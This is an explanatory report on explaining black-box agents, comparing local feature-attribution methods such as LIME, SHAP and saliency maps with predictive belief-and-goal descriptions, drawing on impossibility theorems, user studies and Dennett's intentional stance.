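# Explaining black-box agents: from single decisions to predictions of behaviour

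## Background: two things an explanation of an agent can do

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in observations and chooses actions that affect what happens next. Examples include a robot that carries parcels through a warehouse and a language model that edits files and runs programs for a user. An explanation of an agent can do at least two things. It can account for a decision the agent has already made, or it can let an observer predict what the agent will do in a new situation, and an explanation that does the first well may not help with the second.

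### Basic terms

An agent's policy is the rule that links its observations to its actions. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) reviews methods for explaining agents that learn by trial and reward. It represents a deterministic policy as π(s) = a, which means the agent always takes action a in state s. A random policy, π(a | s), gives each action a probability in state s.

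Randomness limits what any explanation of an agent can do. The research organisation METR keeps a running record, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, of how hard a task AI agents can complete. It runs each agent six times on every task. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on GPT-5, a 2025 model, succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. For the tasks with mixed results, the best possible forecast may be a probability of success.

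A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs an observer can see but whose internal workings are unknown or unreadable. Even if a company publishes every number inside a neural network, readers may still not understand why it acts as it does. Some explanation methods therefore ignore the internal workings and use the agent's observed behaviour, or a simpler model that imitates the agent.

A world model is the picture an agent has, or acts as if it has, of how its environment works. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, treat it as a set of variables linked by mechanisms, and define a belief as any probabilistic statement that follows from the model, such as "80% confident that this decision leads to that outcome". They assume that the agent picks the policy π with the highest E[Y | do(π)], where Y is the agent's measure of success and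 do(π) means acting on the policy. The expectation is taken over the agent's own model, which may be wrong about the real environment. The model only has to track what the system does, and they don't claim that anything inside the system looks like it.

### A robot turns left

Suppose a warehouse robot carrying a parcel reaches the entrance to an aisle and turns left, and an engineer wants to know why.

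One answer is a local explanation, which accounts for a single decision, often by scoring how much each input feature contributed to it. The engineer feeds the policy altered versions of the robot's inputs and finds that the aisle sensor was decisive. If the sensor had read "clear" instead of "blocked", the robot would have gone straight on. Battery level and the floor camera made almost no difference.

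The other answer is a predictive abstraction, a simplified description of the agent from which an observer can work out what it will do in many situations. In this case, the description is that the robot is heading for bay 4 and believes the aisle is blocked. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024) classifies such explanations as teleological because they follow the pattern "x happened in order to bring about y". The philosopher Daniel Dennett uses the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system in this way, by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

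| The engineer's question | Answer from the local explanation | Answer from the predictive abstraction |
|---|---|---|
| Which input decided this turn? | The aisle sensor | None: the belief could have come from any source |
| What if the sensor had read "clear"? | Straight on | Straight on, provided the robot trusts the sensor |
| What if a worker clears the aisle and the robot does not notice? | None, once the robot has left the junction | It keeps to the detour |
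| What if the office readdresses the parcel to bay 7? | None | It makes for bay 7, once the new address reaches it |
| What if a pallet blocks a different aisle further on? | None | It looks for a way round |

Suppose the blockage clears but the robot doesn't notice, perhaps because a strip of tape covers the sensor's lens. While the robot stands at the junction with its sensor still reading "blocked", its inputs are the same as before, so a deterministic policy gives the same action, and the engineer can predict this without an explanation. Knowing that the robot believes the way is blocked becomes useful a minute later, when it is two junctions along, its inputs are quite different, and the engineer wonders whether it will double back. Similarly, if the office changes the address while the radio link is down, the engineer should expect the parcel at bay 4, because that is the address the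 robot still has.

The local explanation is still useful. A mechanic can use it to find the right part if the turn was a mistake. It also helps rule out bad abstractions. For example, if the robot had been heading for a charging point on the left, the aisle sensor should not have mattered. But even a good explanation of one decision does not settle which description of the robot is correct. The robot may simply turn left whenever that sensor reads "blocked", with no destination involved. This rule fits the turn and the sensor score as well as the bay 4 description does, but it gives a different forecast if the new address is to the right.

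Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2022) make the same division in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*. They write that local explanations provide no information about how an agent behaves in different contexts, while demonstrations of its actions across many situations don't show what information it used. They showed 133 people short video summaries of agents playing the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man, some with an overlay marking the parts of the screen that most influenced each move. The summaries helped more with identifying an agent's goals, and the overlays with identifying what it was responding to. But the evidence for the overlays is weak, because adding them made no statistically significant difference to people's scores. Choosing better moments for the summary did make a significant difference.

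Prediction gets harder under distribution shift, which is a difference between the situations in which people observed an agent and those in which they must predict its behaviour. Suppose the engineer watched the robot through the autumn, when pallets blocked the aisle one day in ten, and needs a forecast for December, when they block it nine days in ten. Here only the frequency of blockages changes, but the manager could also change how the warehouse works by making the aisle one-way. Bellot and colleagues count both changes as shifts. After either one, descriptions of the robot that agreed on every journey the engineer saw can lead to different predictions.

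### What people want from an explanation

The word "explanation" covers several aims, and a method that serves one can fail another.

Sometimes an explanation is meant to justify a decision to the person it affects. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on its judgment in the case, such a customer can demand an account of which personal data were used in the decision and how, clear enough to understand and challenge. Giving the customer the algorithm does not meet this standard, but a local explanation of how much different data would have changed the result might.

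Even a clear account of a decision's inputs does not fully justify the decision. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) distinguishes which inputs mattered from why the standard is just, how to get an outcome corrected, and who approved the judgment. LIME and SHAP, two widely used tools for scoring input features, help show which inputs mattered, but their scores do not show that a refusal was lawful or fair.

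Engineers and scientists may instead want a description of the internal mechanism. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Chalmers (2025) reserves "explainability" for explanations aimed at ordinary people and "interpretability", in its narrower sense, for explanations aimed at theorists. He then divides interpretability into a behavioural kind, which studies inputs and outputs, and a mechanistic kind, which studies what happens inside the system. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), mechanistic researchers look for features, circuits and learned algorithms, which are roughly the patterns a network encodes, the groups of components that process them, and the procedures these together form. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, contrasts this search for the algorithm with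 the older practice of asking which inputs or neurons correlate with behaviour. For the robot, a mechanistic account would trace how the network turns the sensor's signal into a steering command.

Researchers have not settled how complete such an account can be. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) describes how a Google DeepMind team moved from aiming to reverse-engineer whole networks to doing work that it can check against concrete tasks on existing models.

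The remaining aim is prediction, which overlaps with the study of mechanisms. Chalmers argues that to understand an AI system, people will need to know its goals and its models of the world, and that finding which concepts are active inside it will not reveal these. If an engineer found "bay 4" active in the robot's network, it could mark the robot's destination, the place it had just left or a place to avoid, and each would lead to a different prediction. Chalmers also allows for looser counterparts of belief and desire that do not require a mind. A thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70, and someone can use this to predict what it will do without settling whether it thinks.

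From here on, this report judges explanations mainly by how well they help an observer predict the agent's behaviour, because the observer can write down a forecast, wait, and check it. Other measures are easier to game. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which applies findings from the social sciences to the subject, warns that explainer and listener may have different goals. If the explainer wants to win trust, a less likely but more convincing story can work better than the true cause. Such a story should do badly once the listener uses it to make a forecast.

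The choice has drawbacks. A manager may correctly predict that the robot will always serve bay 4 last and still owe the staff there a reason. A description can also predict well but be wrong about the mechanism, which makes it a poor guide for repairing the machine. And some questions about an agent cannot be answered from its behaviour alone. For example, Bellot and colleagues prove, for one standard definition of fairness, that observers cannot infer from an agent's behaviour whether it regards its own decisions as fair.

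### Why prediction matters more as agents become more capable

An engineer can test a robot arm that repeats one motion by watching it. But a delivery robot that passes twenty junctions with three exits at each has about 3.5 billion possible routes, not counting blocked aisles or changed addresses. Explaining its turns one at a time would never cover all these routes. Each turn also determines which junction comes next, so one wrong prediction early in a journey can make all the later ones wrong.

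Language-model agents have far more options than that, and testers are struggling to keep up. METR measures an agent's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, at which it expects the agent to succeed half the time. This is a measure of difficulty, not of how long an agent can run unattended. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Those tasks are mostly self-contained software problems with clear criteria for success. Ordinary work is messier, so even thorough tests are run under conditions that differ from those of the job.

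UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reports a similar difficulty from a joint testing exercise by several countries. It writes that traditional evaluation methods have not given reliable insight into how autonomous agents behave, and that earlier exercises showed that small changes in method could greatly affect the results.

Describing an agent by its goals and beliefs is attractive in these conditions because the description can be used to predict behaviour in situations that nobody has tested. Bellot and colleagues give this as a reason for studying such descriptions, which they say may support reasonable predictions even where comprehensive safety evaluation is untenable, though whether those predictions deserve confidence is a separate question.

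### Three questions, and the evidence on them

Philosophers have argued for decades, mostly about humans and animals, over why a description in terms of beliefs and goals should predict anything when the person using it may never have looked inside the system. Mathematicians have asked the narrower question of when an agent's behaviour is enough to recover a goal or a world model. Experiments add two kinds of evidence. In some, people watch artificial agents and guess their next moves. In others, researchers compare the apparent beliefs and goals of language models with what the models go on to do.

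Theorems matter most for what such a description can guarantee once conditions change, because a guarantee has to cover cases nobody has observed. They hold exactly, but only for agents that meet their assumptions. A real warehouse robot may fail to choose the action that best serves its own goal, or may pursue a goal other than the one its makers measured.

The obvious way to test an explanation is to give it to an observer, change the situation and ask what the agent will do. Researchers use the term counterfactual simulatability for how well an explanation helps the observer predict this. Saulières counted 176 works on explaining whole policies, 90 on single actions and 13 on sequences of actions, so the field has not neglected explanations of more than single actions. But only 55 of the 238 papers squarely within the field included a user study. Other evidence on whether explanations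 help predict behaviour comes from theorems and controlled tests on local explanations, and from reports of real incidents in which investigators explained an AI system's conduct by its motives. Incident reports describe agents in the settings that matter most, but investigators usually write them after the outcome is known, when a motive is easiest to find.

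## Theorems and tests on local explanations

The engineer in the warehouse found that the aisle sensor was decisive by changing its reading and seeing what the robot would do. The best-known local methods also examine how a system responds to altered inputs, but most of them reduce the results to one score per feature. How much an observer can predict from those scores is partly a mathematical question, and the results for complex systems are discouraging.

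### How the main methods work

*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced LIME, which fits a simple model to a system's outputs near one input. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the input, runs the system on each, and fits a weighted sum of a few features to the results, with the weights serving as the explanation. If income gets a positive weight in a loan decision, the system tended to favour higher incomes among similar applications. LIME needs no access to the system's internals, but someone has to decide how close to the input counts as "near".

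Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the SHAP method on them. Here the features are the players, and the winnings are the gap between the system's output on this input and its average output. Imagine hiding all the features and then revealing them one at a time. While some are still hidden, the program averages the output over their possible values. Each new feature moves that average, and the movement is the feature's marginal contribution. Its size depends on which features came earlier, so the program averages over every possible order:

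φⱼ = average over all orders of [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

Here S is the set of features that come before feature j, and v(S) is the average output once the features in S are known.

A saliency map is a heatmap over an image. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) computes it from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each pixel changes. For agents that play video games, *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) instead disturbs one small patch of the screen at a time and measures how much this changes the agent's preferences among actions and its estimate of future reward.

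A counterfactual example is an altered input that gets a different decision, such as the same loan application with a higher income. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed using these examples to help people understand, contest or change automated decisions. Ideally, the example is the closest input to the original that gets a different decision. In practice, programs usually return a nearby one without checking that it is the closest.

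### Two robots with the same Shapley values

Suppose the warehouse robot looks at two things, whether the aisle sensor reads "blocked" and whether the parcel is urgent. It computes a score and turns left if the score is above 2.5. All four combinations are equally common. Here are two possible robots:

| Sensor | Parcel | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | Urgent | 3, turns left | 3, turns left |
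| Blocked | Ordinary | 2, straight on | 4, turns left |
| Clear | Urgent | 1, straight on | 3, turns left |
| Clear | Ordinary | 0, straight on | −4, straight on |

Both robots have an average score of 1.5. The engineer watches one of them turn left while its sensor reads "blocked" and it is carrying an urgent parcel, then computes the Shapley values for that turn.

For robot A, revealing the sensor first moves the average from 1.5 to 2.5, and revealing the parcel then moves it to 3. In the other order, the parcel moves it from 1.5 to 2 and the sensor from 2 to 3. The sensor contributes 1 and the parcel 0.5 in both orders, so their Shapley values are 1 and 0.5.

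For robot B, revealing the sensor first raises the average from 1.5 to 3.5, and revealing the parcel then lowers it to 3. In the other order, the parcel raises it from 1.5 to 3 and the sensor adds nothing. The sensor's contributions of 2 and 0 average to 1. The parcel's contributions of −0.5 and 1.5 average to 0.5.

The two robots have the same input, output and Shapley values, but robot A turns left only if the aisle is blocked and the parcel is urgent, while either is enough for robot B. With a clear aisle, A would have gone straight on and B would still have turned left. The engineer can't tell the robots apart from the scores, because the scores and the output supply only three numbers, while each robot has four outputs, one for each combination of the two features. With twenty features, the Shapley values give twenty equations in more than a million unknown averages.

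Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only scores of their kind that satisfy some reasonable conditions, such as adding up to the right total. But, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, the proof doesn't settle how to average over the hidden features. Suppose urgent parcels turn up only when the aisle is blocked, and both happen half the time. Robot A's values are still 1 and 0.5 if the program ignores this link and mixes the two features freely, but they become 0.75 each if it takes the link into account. Most software mixes features freely because that is easier to compute, even though it means running the system on combinations that never occur.

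### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem is general. Their main theorem covers every scoring method with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the output on this input minus the average output over a baseline, which is a reference set of inputs. In symbols, Σφⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)].
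- **Linearity:** if the system simply adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's score is the one its own function would get alone.

SHAP has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, another popular method, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline input to the actual one. The theorem does not cover LIME or plain gradients.

It also requires the class of possible systems to include ones that behave in any given way near the input and are piecewise linear further out. Neural networks of moderate size easily meet this condition. Finally, some of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood the observer is asking about, as it nearly always does.

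The proof is easiest to see with a single feature, where completeness forces the score to be f(x) − E[f(X)]. Raising or lowering the system's outputs far from x changes the average, and therefore the score, without changing how the system behaves near x. One can choose those distant outputs to produce any score, so a system that rises near x and one that falls near x can have identical scores.

Now suppose an observer uses the scores to decide between two claims about nearby behaviour, such as "raising this feature raises the output" and "raising it lowers the output". Let specificity be the observer's chance of being right when the first claim is true, and sensitivity the chance when the second is true, each taken over the worst case among the possible systems. Bilodeau and colleagues show that

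specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves 0.5 on both, which reaches this limit. So without further knowledge about the system, the observer is not guaranteed to do better than chance.

The theorem concerns a worst case, which can be very unlike the systems people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues answer this objection with a proof and an experiment. For the simple functions axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a bell curve, they prove that under certain conditions the sign of the score is wrong about the local slope between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images, and checked whether the scores could be used to tell which way to change a feature to raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to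 random guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did noticeably better than guessing on images.

They propose querying the system instead of relying on the scores, by changing a feature many times and checking whether the output changes. This comes with a guarantee if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. Their example is checking whether a 5% change in ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark, can move the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 queries detect a real effect over 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm. By the same formula, a single feature needs only five queries, so the number of queries rises steeply as more features interact.

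The engineer did something similar with the aisle sensor. It works because the engineer already knew which question to ask, and the answer covers only the neighbourhood of inputs that the engineer tried.

### What an explanation rules out

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) extends the negative result to other methods and also shows where it stops holding. It starts with all the functions that an observer thinks the system might be computing, keeps those that match the observed output, and then keeps only those that would also have produced the same explanation. The explanation counts as informative if the remaining functions are less flexible as a group, meaning less able to fit random labels, so eliminating a few odd functions is not enough.

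| Explanation | Uninformative if the system could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | Gradients are limited in size and change slowly |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a known limit |
| Anchor, a rule under which the output usually stays the same | A decision tree of any depth | The depth has a known limit, or the rule has no exceptions |
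| Counterfactual example | Any continuous function, or a tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a known limit, or no closer input gets a different decision |

The gradient result reverses the construction that Bilodeau and colleagues used. Any function can be altered in a tiny region around the input to have the required gradient there, while its behaviour everywhere else stays the same. An observer therefore can't infer anything about the function's behaviour outside that region from the gradient.

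Günther and colleagues also show that an explanation becomes informative if it covers a region instead of a point, which is why a rule without exceptions works. A developer could also make an explanation informative by vouching that it changes little among neighbouring inputs. Models that are "simple" in this sense can still be useful, since researchers have built accurate image classifiers whose gradients change slowly. But the theory only distinguishes some information from none, so it doesn't measure whether there is enough to act on.

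One could object that it is unfair to judge a local explanation by what it reveals about the whole function, since it is only meant to account for one decision. Günther and colleagues answer that the methods all probe the system at other inputs, so their results ought to narrow down what the system does there. This seems right if the goal is prediction, but it is less convincing for a refused customer, who may care about only one other input. "You would have got the contract with €200 more income" is useful to that person even if it barely narrows down the function.

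Correlated features can also make explanations unreliable. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) study rankings of features by their overall importance to a model, rather than scores for one decision. If income and debt-to-income ratio carry much the same information, training the same model twice from different random starting points can produce one version that relies more on income and another that relies more on the ratio. A ranking that stays the same after retraining must then be wrong about one version, unless it declares a tie. They proved this with computer-checked mathematics and found such instability in 68% of 77 public datasets. Averaging the scores of 25 or more retrained models makes the ranking stable, but the ranking then includes ties. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that separate scores can fail even for simple functions with a single correlated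 group of features, and instead gives one score to a whole group.

Some criticisms of these scores don't matter for prediction. *Explainable AI needs formalization* objects that SHAP, LIME and other methods give importance to "suppressor" variables, which have no statistical link to the outcome being predicted. For example, a system might use a light reading to correct a camera image. The scores would mislead a scientist who took them to mean that the light level is related to the outcome, but someone who wants to predict the system's behaviour should know that it uses the light reading.

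### Whether explanations help people predict a classifier

An explanation that comes without a guarantee could still, in principle, help people. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this on 32 undergraduates with some training in computing or statistics. The students had to predict the outputs of two small neural networks. One classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from tabular records whether a person earned over $50,000 a year.

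Each student predicted the network's outputs before and after seeing explanations. The explanation's uplift is the student's improvement between the two rounds. In some tests, students saw explained examples and then predicted the output for new inputs. In others, they saw an input, its output and an explanation, then predicted the output for an edited version of the input. In earlier studies, explanations had often revealed the answer, so Hase and Bansal kept explained examples separate from new test inputs. They also included equal numbers of the network's correct and incorrect outputs, so students couldn't do well by simply giving the correct label.

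LIME raised accuracy on the tabular data by 11.25 percentage points, from a baseline of about 71%. On film reviews it added one point, a gain indistinguishable from zero. The only other clear gain came on edited inputs, where explanations that pointed to a similar known case added 9.5 points to a baseline of about 63%. Those explanations came from a network built to produce them, so they aren't available for an arbitrary black box. Combining several types of explanation produced no clear gain.

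Even the successes call for some caution. The margins of error were nearly nine points either way. Of the twenty comparisons in the two main sets of results, two passed the usual 5% threshold, and we would expect one to pass by luck.

In one failure, the network judged "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" to be positive, and an anchor explanation gave the word "bittersweet" as the condition. The edit replaced that word with "teary", so the rule no longer applied and didn't help students predict the network's judgment of the edited review. Hase and Bansal also found no evidence that students predicted more accurately with explanations they rated higher, so users' satisfaction is poor evidence that an explanation works. Later researchers have run similar tests on language models, and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) does so with feature scores put into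 words.

### Saliency maps and the stories people tell about them

Researchers had found problems with saliency maps before they tried them on agents. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) compares maps from trained networks with maps from networks that have random internal numbers or were trained on shuffled labels. If a map explains what a network has learned, it should look quite different for these networks. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods fully passed. Even an edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, produces pictures that look similar to the maps. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) defends some of the methods by showing that the test's result depends on the images. When an image contains several objects and only one determines the answer, methods that had looked doubtful highlight that object.

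With agents, people go further and infer strategies from the maps. In the Atari game Breakout, a player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. If an agent's saliency map highlights the area around a gap in the wall, people may conclude, perhaps wrongly, that the agent has learned to aim for the gap so that the ball can break bricks from behind.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, looked at how often researchers check such stories. They searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that relied on saliency maps. Only three came with further experimental evidence. They then tested three stories of this kind themselves, using versions of Atari games that let them change the state of the game directly:

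- **Aiming for the gap in Breakout:** they slid the whole brick pattern sideways. If the agent had learned to recognise gaps, the bright region should have moved with the gap. Instead, its brightness depended heavily on where on the screen the gap was.
- **Using the score in Amidar, a maze game:** the displayed score was nearly always bright, as if the agent used it as a guide. They froze the score, reset it, randomised it or made it count down. The agent's results worsened by different amounts, but the brightness followed almost the same course each time.
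- **Watching for nearby enemies in Amidar:** enemies seemed to light up as they approached. Measurements showed no meaningful relationship between distance and brightness, and moving the enemies closer had almost no effect.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are good for suggesting hypotheses but not for confirming them. Their Breakout test measured the map and not the movement of the paddle, so it shows that the map was bad evidence that the agent aims for gaps, but not that the agent never does. They also tested only one type of agent on two games. Still, their criticism has held up reasonably well. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes earlier work with saliency maps on agents as mainly exploratory, and tries to make such work more systematic.

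### What changes when decisions come in sequence

A local explanation, even an accurate one, is less useful for predicting the behaviour of an agent than that of a classifier, because an agent's actions affect the situations it faces later.

One reason is that rewards can come much later. The robot might turn left now so that it passes a charging point in an hour. A feature score can show that the battery reading mattered, but the charging point is not among the inputs at this junction, so it gets no score.

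An action can also belong to more than one plan. A left turn caused by the aisle sensor could be a detour to bay 4 or the start of a trip to bay 7, and the explanation of the turn would be the same either way.

An agent also helps to create its own future inputs. If an observer predicts each turn correctly 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance of predicting a whole route of twenty junctions correctly is only 36%.

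The scores themselves also depend on where the agent goes and what happens there, because SHAP compares an input with the agent's average input. In the autumn, when robot A's sensor reads "blocked" one time in ten, the sensor's Shapley value for the left turn is 1.8. In December, when it reads "blocked" nine times in ten, the value for the same turn is 0.2, even though the robot's policy hasn't changed. An engineer who compared the two values might well think that the robot had stopped relying on its sensor.

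Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2023), in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, tried to adapt local explanation to these conditions. They explain where a policy is heading from the current state, instead of which inputs led to the current action. Their program works out which states the agent could reach within a fixed number of moves, and how likely the policy is to take it from one to another. It groups states that the policy is likely to move between. Within each group, it looks for "strategic states", which lie on many of the likely paths out of the group. In a simple maze of four rooms, the groups match the rooms almost exactly, and the strategic states are the doorways.

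The method was tested on a small version of Pac-Man with two agents, one trained to eat food and the other to hunt the ghost. People saw explanations and had to say which agent the explanations described. Removing likely duplicates left 32 sets of answers. People did significantly better with strategic states than with a rival method that groups states by the action the agent takes. They chose "unclear" less than 5% of the time with strategic states, compared with more than 25% with the rival method.

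The result is encouraging, but people only had to choose between two known goals. They did not predict the agent's next move, and nobody answered without an explanation, so the study does not measure how much the explanations improve prediction. The method also needs to know or simulate how the environment responds to each action. Its explanations go beyond feature scores. "It is heading for that doorway" is a simple abstraction that people can use to predict the agent's behaviour, even if something pushes the agent off its path.

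*The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) keeps the saliency map, but the agent chooses what to highlight by modelling what an observer would infer about its policy from each possible highlight. In a simple tunnel environment, the agent mostly highlights obstacles and the regions where it gets a reward, and leaves out regions that would suggest a different policy. These early results don't include tests on people.

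### Where local explanations are still useful

Local explanations can still help a person contest a decision. The person can use a counterfactual example without understanding the rest of the system, and can check it by asking for the altered application to be run. Feature scores are harder to defend as a way of meeting legal duties. Günther and colleagues doubt that current local methods are suitable for the European Union's AI Act unless developers supply further information about the system.

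Debugging is a better use for the scores, because a wrong lead does little harm if the engineer tests it. In the experiments in *Why Should I Trust You?*, non-experts used LIME to pick which of two classifiers would do better in the real world. They also improved a bad text classifier by finding features it should not have used. Both tasks involved looking for faults in the model rather than predicting its output on a particular new input.

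LIME did help people predict a classifier's outputs on tabular data. This fits the theorems if, as Bilodeau and colleagues suspect, networks trained on tables often learn quite simple functions, since a weighted sum can describe such a function well near a given input. An engineer can check whether this is true of a particular system by creating new altered inputs, predicting the outputs from LIME's weights, and comparing those predictions with the system's actual outputs.

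## The argument for describing agents by beliefs and goals

A feature score applies to one input and, at best, to similar inputs. A description such as "The robot is heading for bay 4 and believes the aisle is blocked" also helps an observer predict what the robot will do at junctions it has not reached yet, and the observer can arrive at it without examining the robot's internals. It is not obvious why such descriptions should work. Dennett gave the best-known answer, and much of the later writing on the beliefs and goals of machines either builds on it or disputes it.

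### Three stances

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, distinguishes three strategies, or stances, for predicting a system. In the physical stance, the observer finds out what the system is made of and what is acting on it, then applies the laws of physics. A cook does a simple version of this when predicting what will happen to a pot on a hot burner. In the design stance, the observer ignores what the system is made of and assumes that it will do what its maker meant it to do. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at its face, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The observer has to return to the physical stance when the clock can't work as designed, for example because someone has pumped it full of liquid helium.

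The intentional stance is for systems whose design is also out of reach. It has four steps:

1. Decide to treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what it ought to want, on the same grounds.
4. Predict that it will act to get what it wants in the light of what it believes.

The method depends mainly on what the agent ought to believe and want. Dennett's rule for beliefs is to credit the system with every truth that is relevant to its interests and available from its experience. A robot that has scanned the aisle knows that the pallet is there, but not what colour it is, because nothing the robot does depends on the colour. A false belief needs an explanation of how it arose, built mostly from true beliefs. For example, the robot wrongly believes that the aisle is still blocked because it correctly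 believes that its sensor read "blocked" a minute ago. Dennett first credits people with basic desires, such as survival, food and comfort. More unusual desires also need an explanation.

The forecasts are usually coarse. A chess player has many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are reasonable, so the stance narrows the options even when it can't pick one. It can't predict a stock trader's exact trades, though it may support a confident forecast that the trader won't buy utilities today. Dennett thinks the coarseness is a strength, because forecasts that leave out the details can be chained together. He imagines the US Secretary of State announcing that he is a paid agent of the KGB. Even though nobody could have predicted the announcement, anyone can predict dozens of its dull consequences, such as a cabinet meeting and letters to newspaper editors.

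### What an observer who tracked only physics would miss

People may use the intentional stance only because they aren't good enough at physics to predict behaviour from it. Dennett discusses a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick in which Martians can predict everything people do by tracking their particles, without ever thinking of them as having beliefs. The Martians would see a person as an engineer sees a thermostat, as a physical mechanism.

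Dennett replies that the Martians could still miss a regularity that is really there. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, and predict every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. Countless other movements, by him or somebody else, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. The Martians miss this regularity if they don't see that all these movements are ways of ordering 500 shares.

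He then has a Martian compete with a human at prediction. They overhear a Mrs. Gardner on the telephone, repeating that her husband will be home within the hour with his boss and telling him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will pull up within the hour and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only by computing every turn and near-collision on the way, and can't understand how the human did it with so little information.

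Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, turns this into a claim about compression. His example is a frame of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety, where ten black dots alternate with ten white ones to make five black bars. Sending the frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. Sending the rule takes far fewer, and the sender can add a list of any dots that break it. If 1% of the dots are wrong, the list has nine entries of about ten bits each, which adds about 90 bits. If a quarter are wrong, even the best code needs about 730 bits for the exceptions. If half are wrong, the rule saves nothing. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot version, whether or not anyone has found that description.

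The same arithmetic applies to agents, because a good forecast shortens the record of what happened. An event with a forecast probability of p takes −log₂ p bits to record. Suppose the warehouse robot has three exits to choose from at every junction. An observer who has no idea which it will take needs log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, to record each turn, and 158 bits for a hundred turns. A second observer uses the description "it takes each parcel to its address by the shortest open route", gives the expected exit a probability of 0.9 and each of the others 0.05, and is right 90 times. This observer needs 90 × 0.15 + 10 × 4.32, or about 57 bits. The description saves about a hundred bits, minus the bits needed to state it.

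The savings in computation can be much larger. Dennett's main illustration is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three comes on or stays on, and every other cell goes off. These rules are the grid's entire physics and are enough to predict it perfectly. In principle, someone could build a working computer out of the shapes that move across the grid and have it play chess. Predicting its next move from the rules would mean computing trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of ticks. An observer who guessed that it was playing chess could instead work out a good move and predict that the computer would make it. This would take minutes, though the prediction would sometimes be wrong, since the program might play badly or stray debris might break the machine.

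*Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) challenges Dennett's test. It argues that the way data scientists work complicates his picture of high-level models as compressed data, and undermines the usual grounds for calling patterns real. This matters more for whether beliefs are real than for forecasting, because the second observer still got 90 turns right.

### Davidson on reasons and McCarthy on machines

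Dennett's fourth step assumes that a belief and a desire together account for an action. Donald Davidson called this pair the "primary reason" for the action, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*. For example, someone flips a switch because she wants light and believes that the switch will provide it. When Davidson wrote about this in 1963, many philosophers thought that reasons could not be causes. *Reasons, actions, and the will* credits him with overturning that consensus, and gives the example of Gilbert, who knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude.

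Davidson's argument depended on the word "because". Gilbert might have decided to propose but knelt at that moment to pick up his keys. Both the plan to propose and the keys make sense of his kneeling, but he knelt only because of the keys. The difference matters for prediction, since he would have knelt even without a plan to propose. Similarly, if the robot turned left because it was heading for bay 4, giving it another address should change where it goes.

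Dennett doesn't require each belief to be a separate item in the head. He gives the example of a restaurant sign reading "Free Lunch", which draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo because more people there can read it. Changing what the sign means to people affects the crowd more than changing its colour. For Dennett, someone who has found a predictive pattern like this has already found a cause, which they can test by varying the sign.

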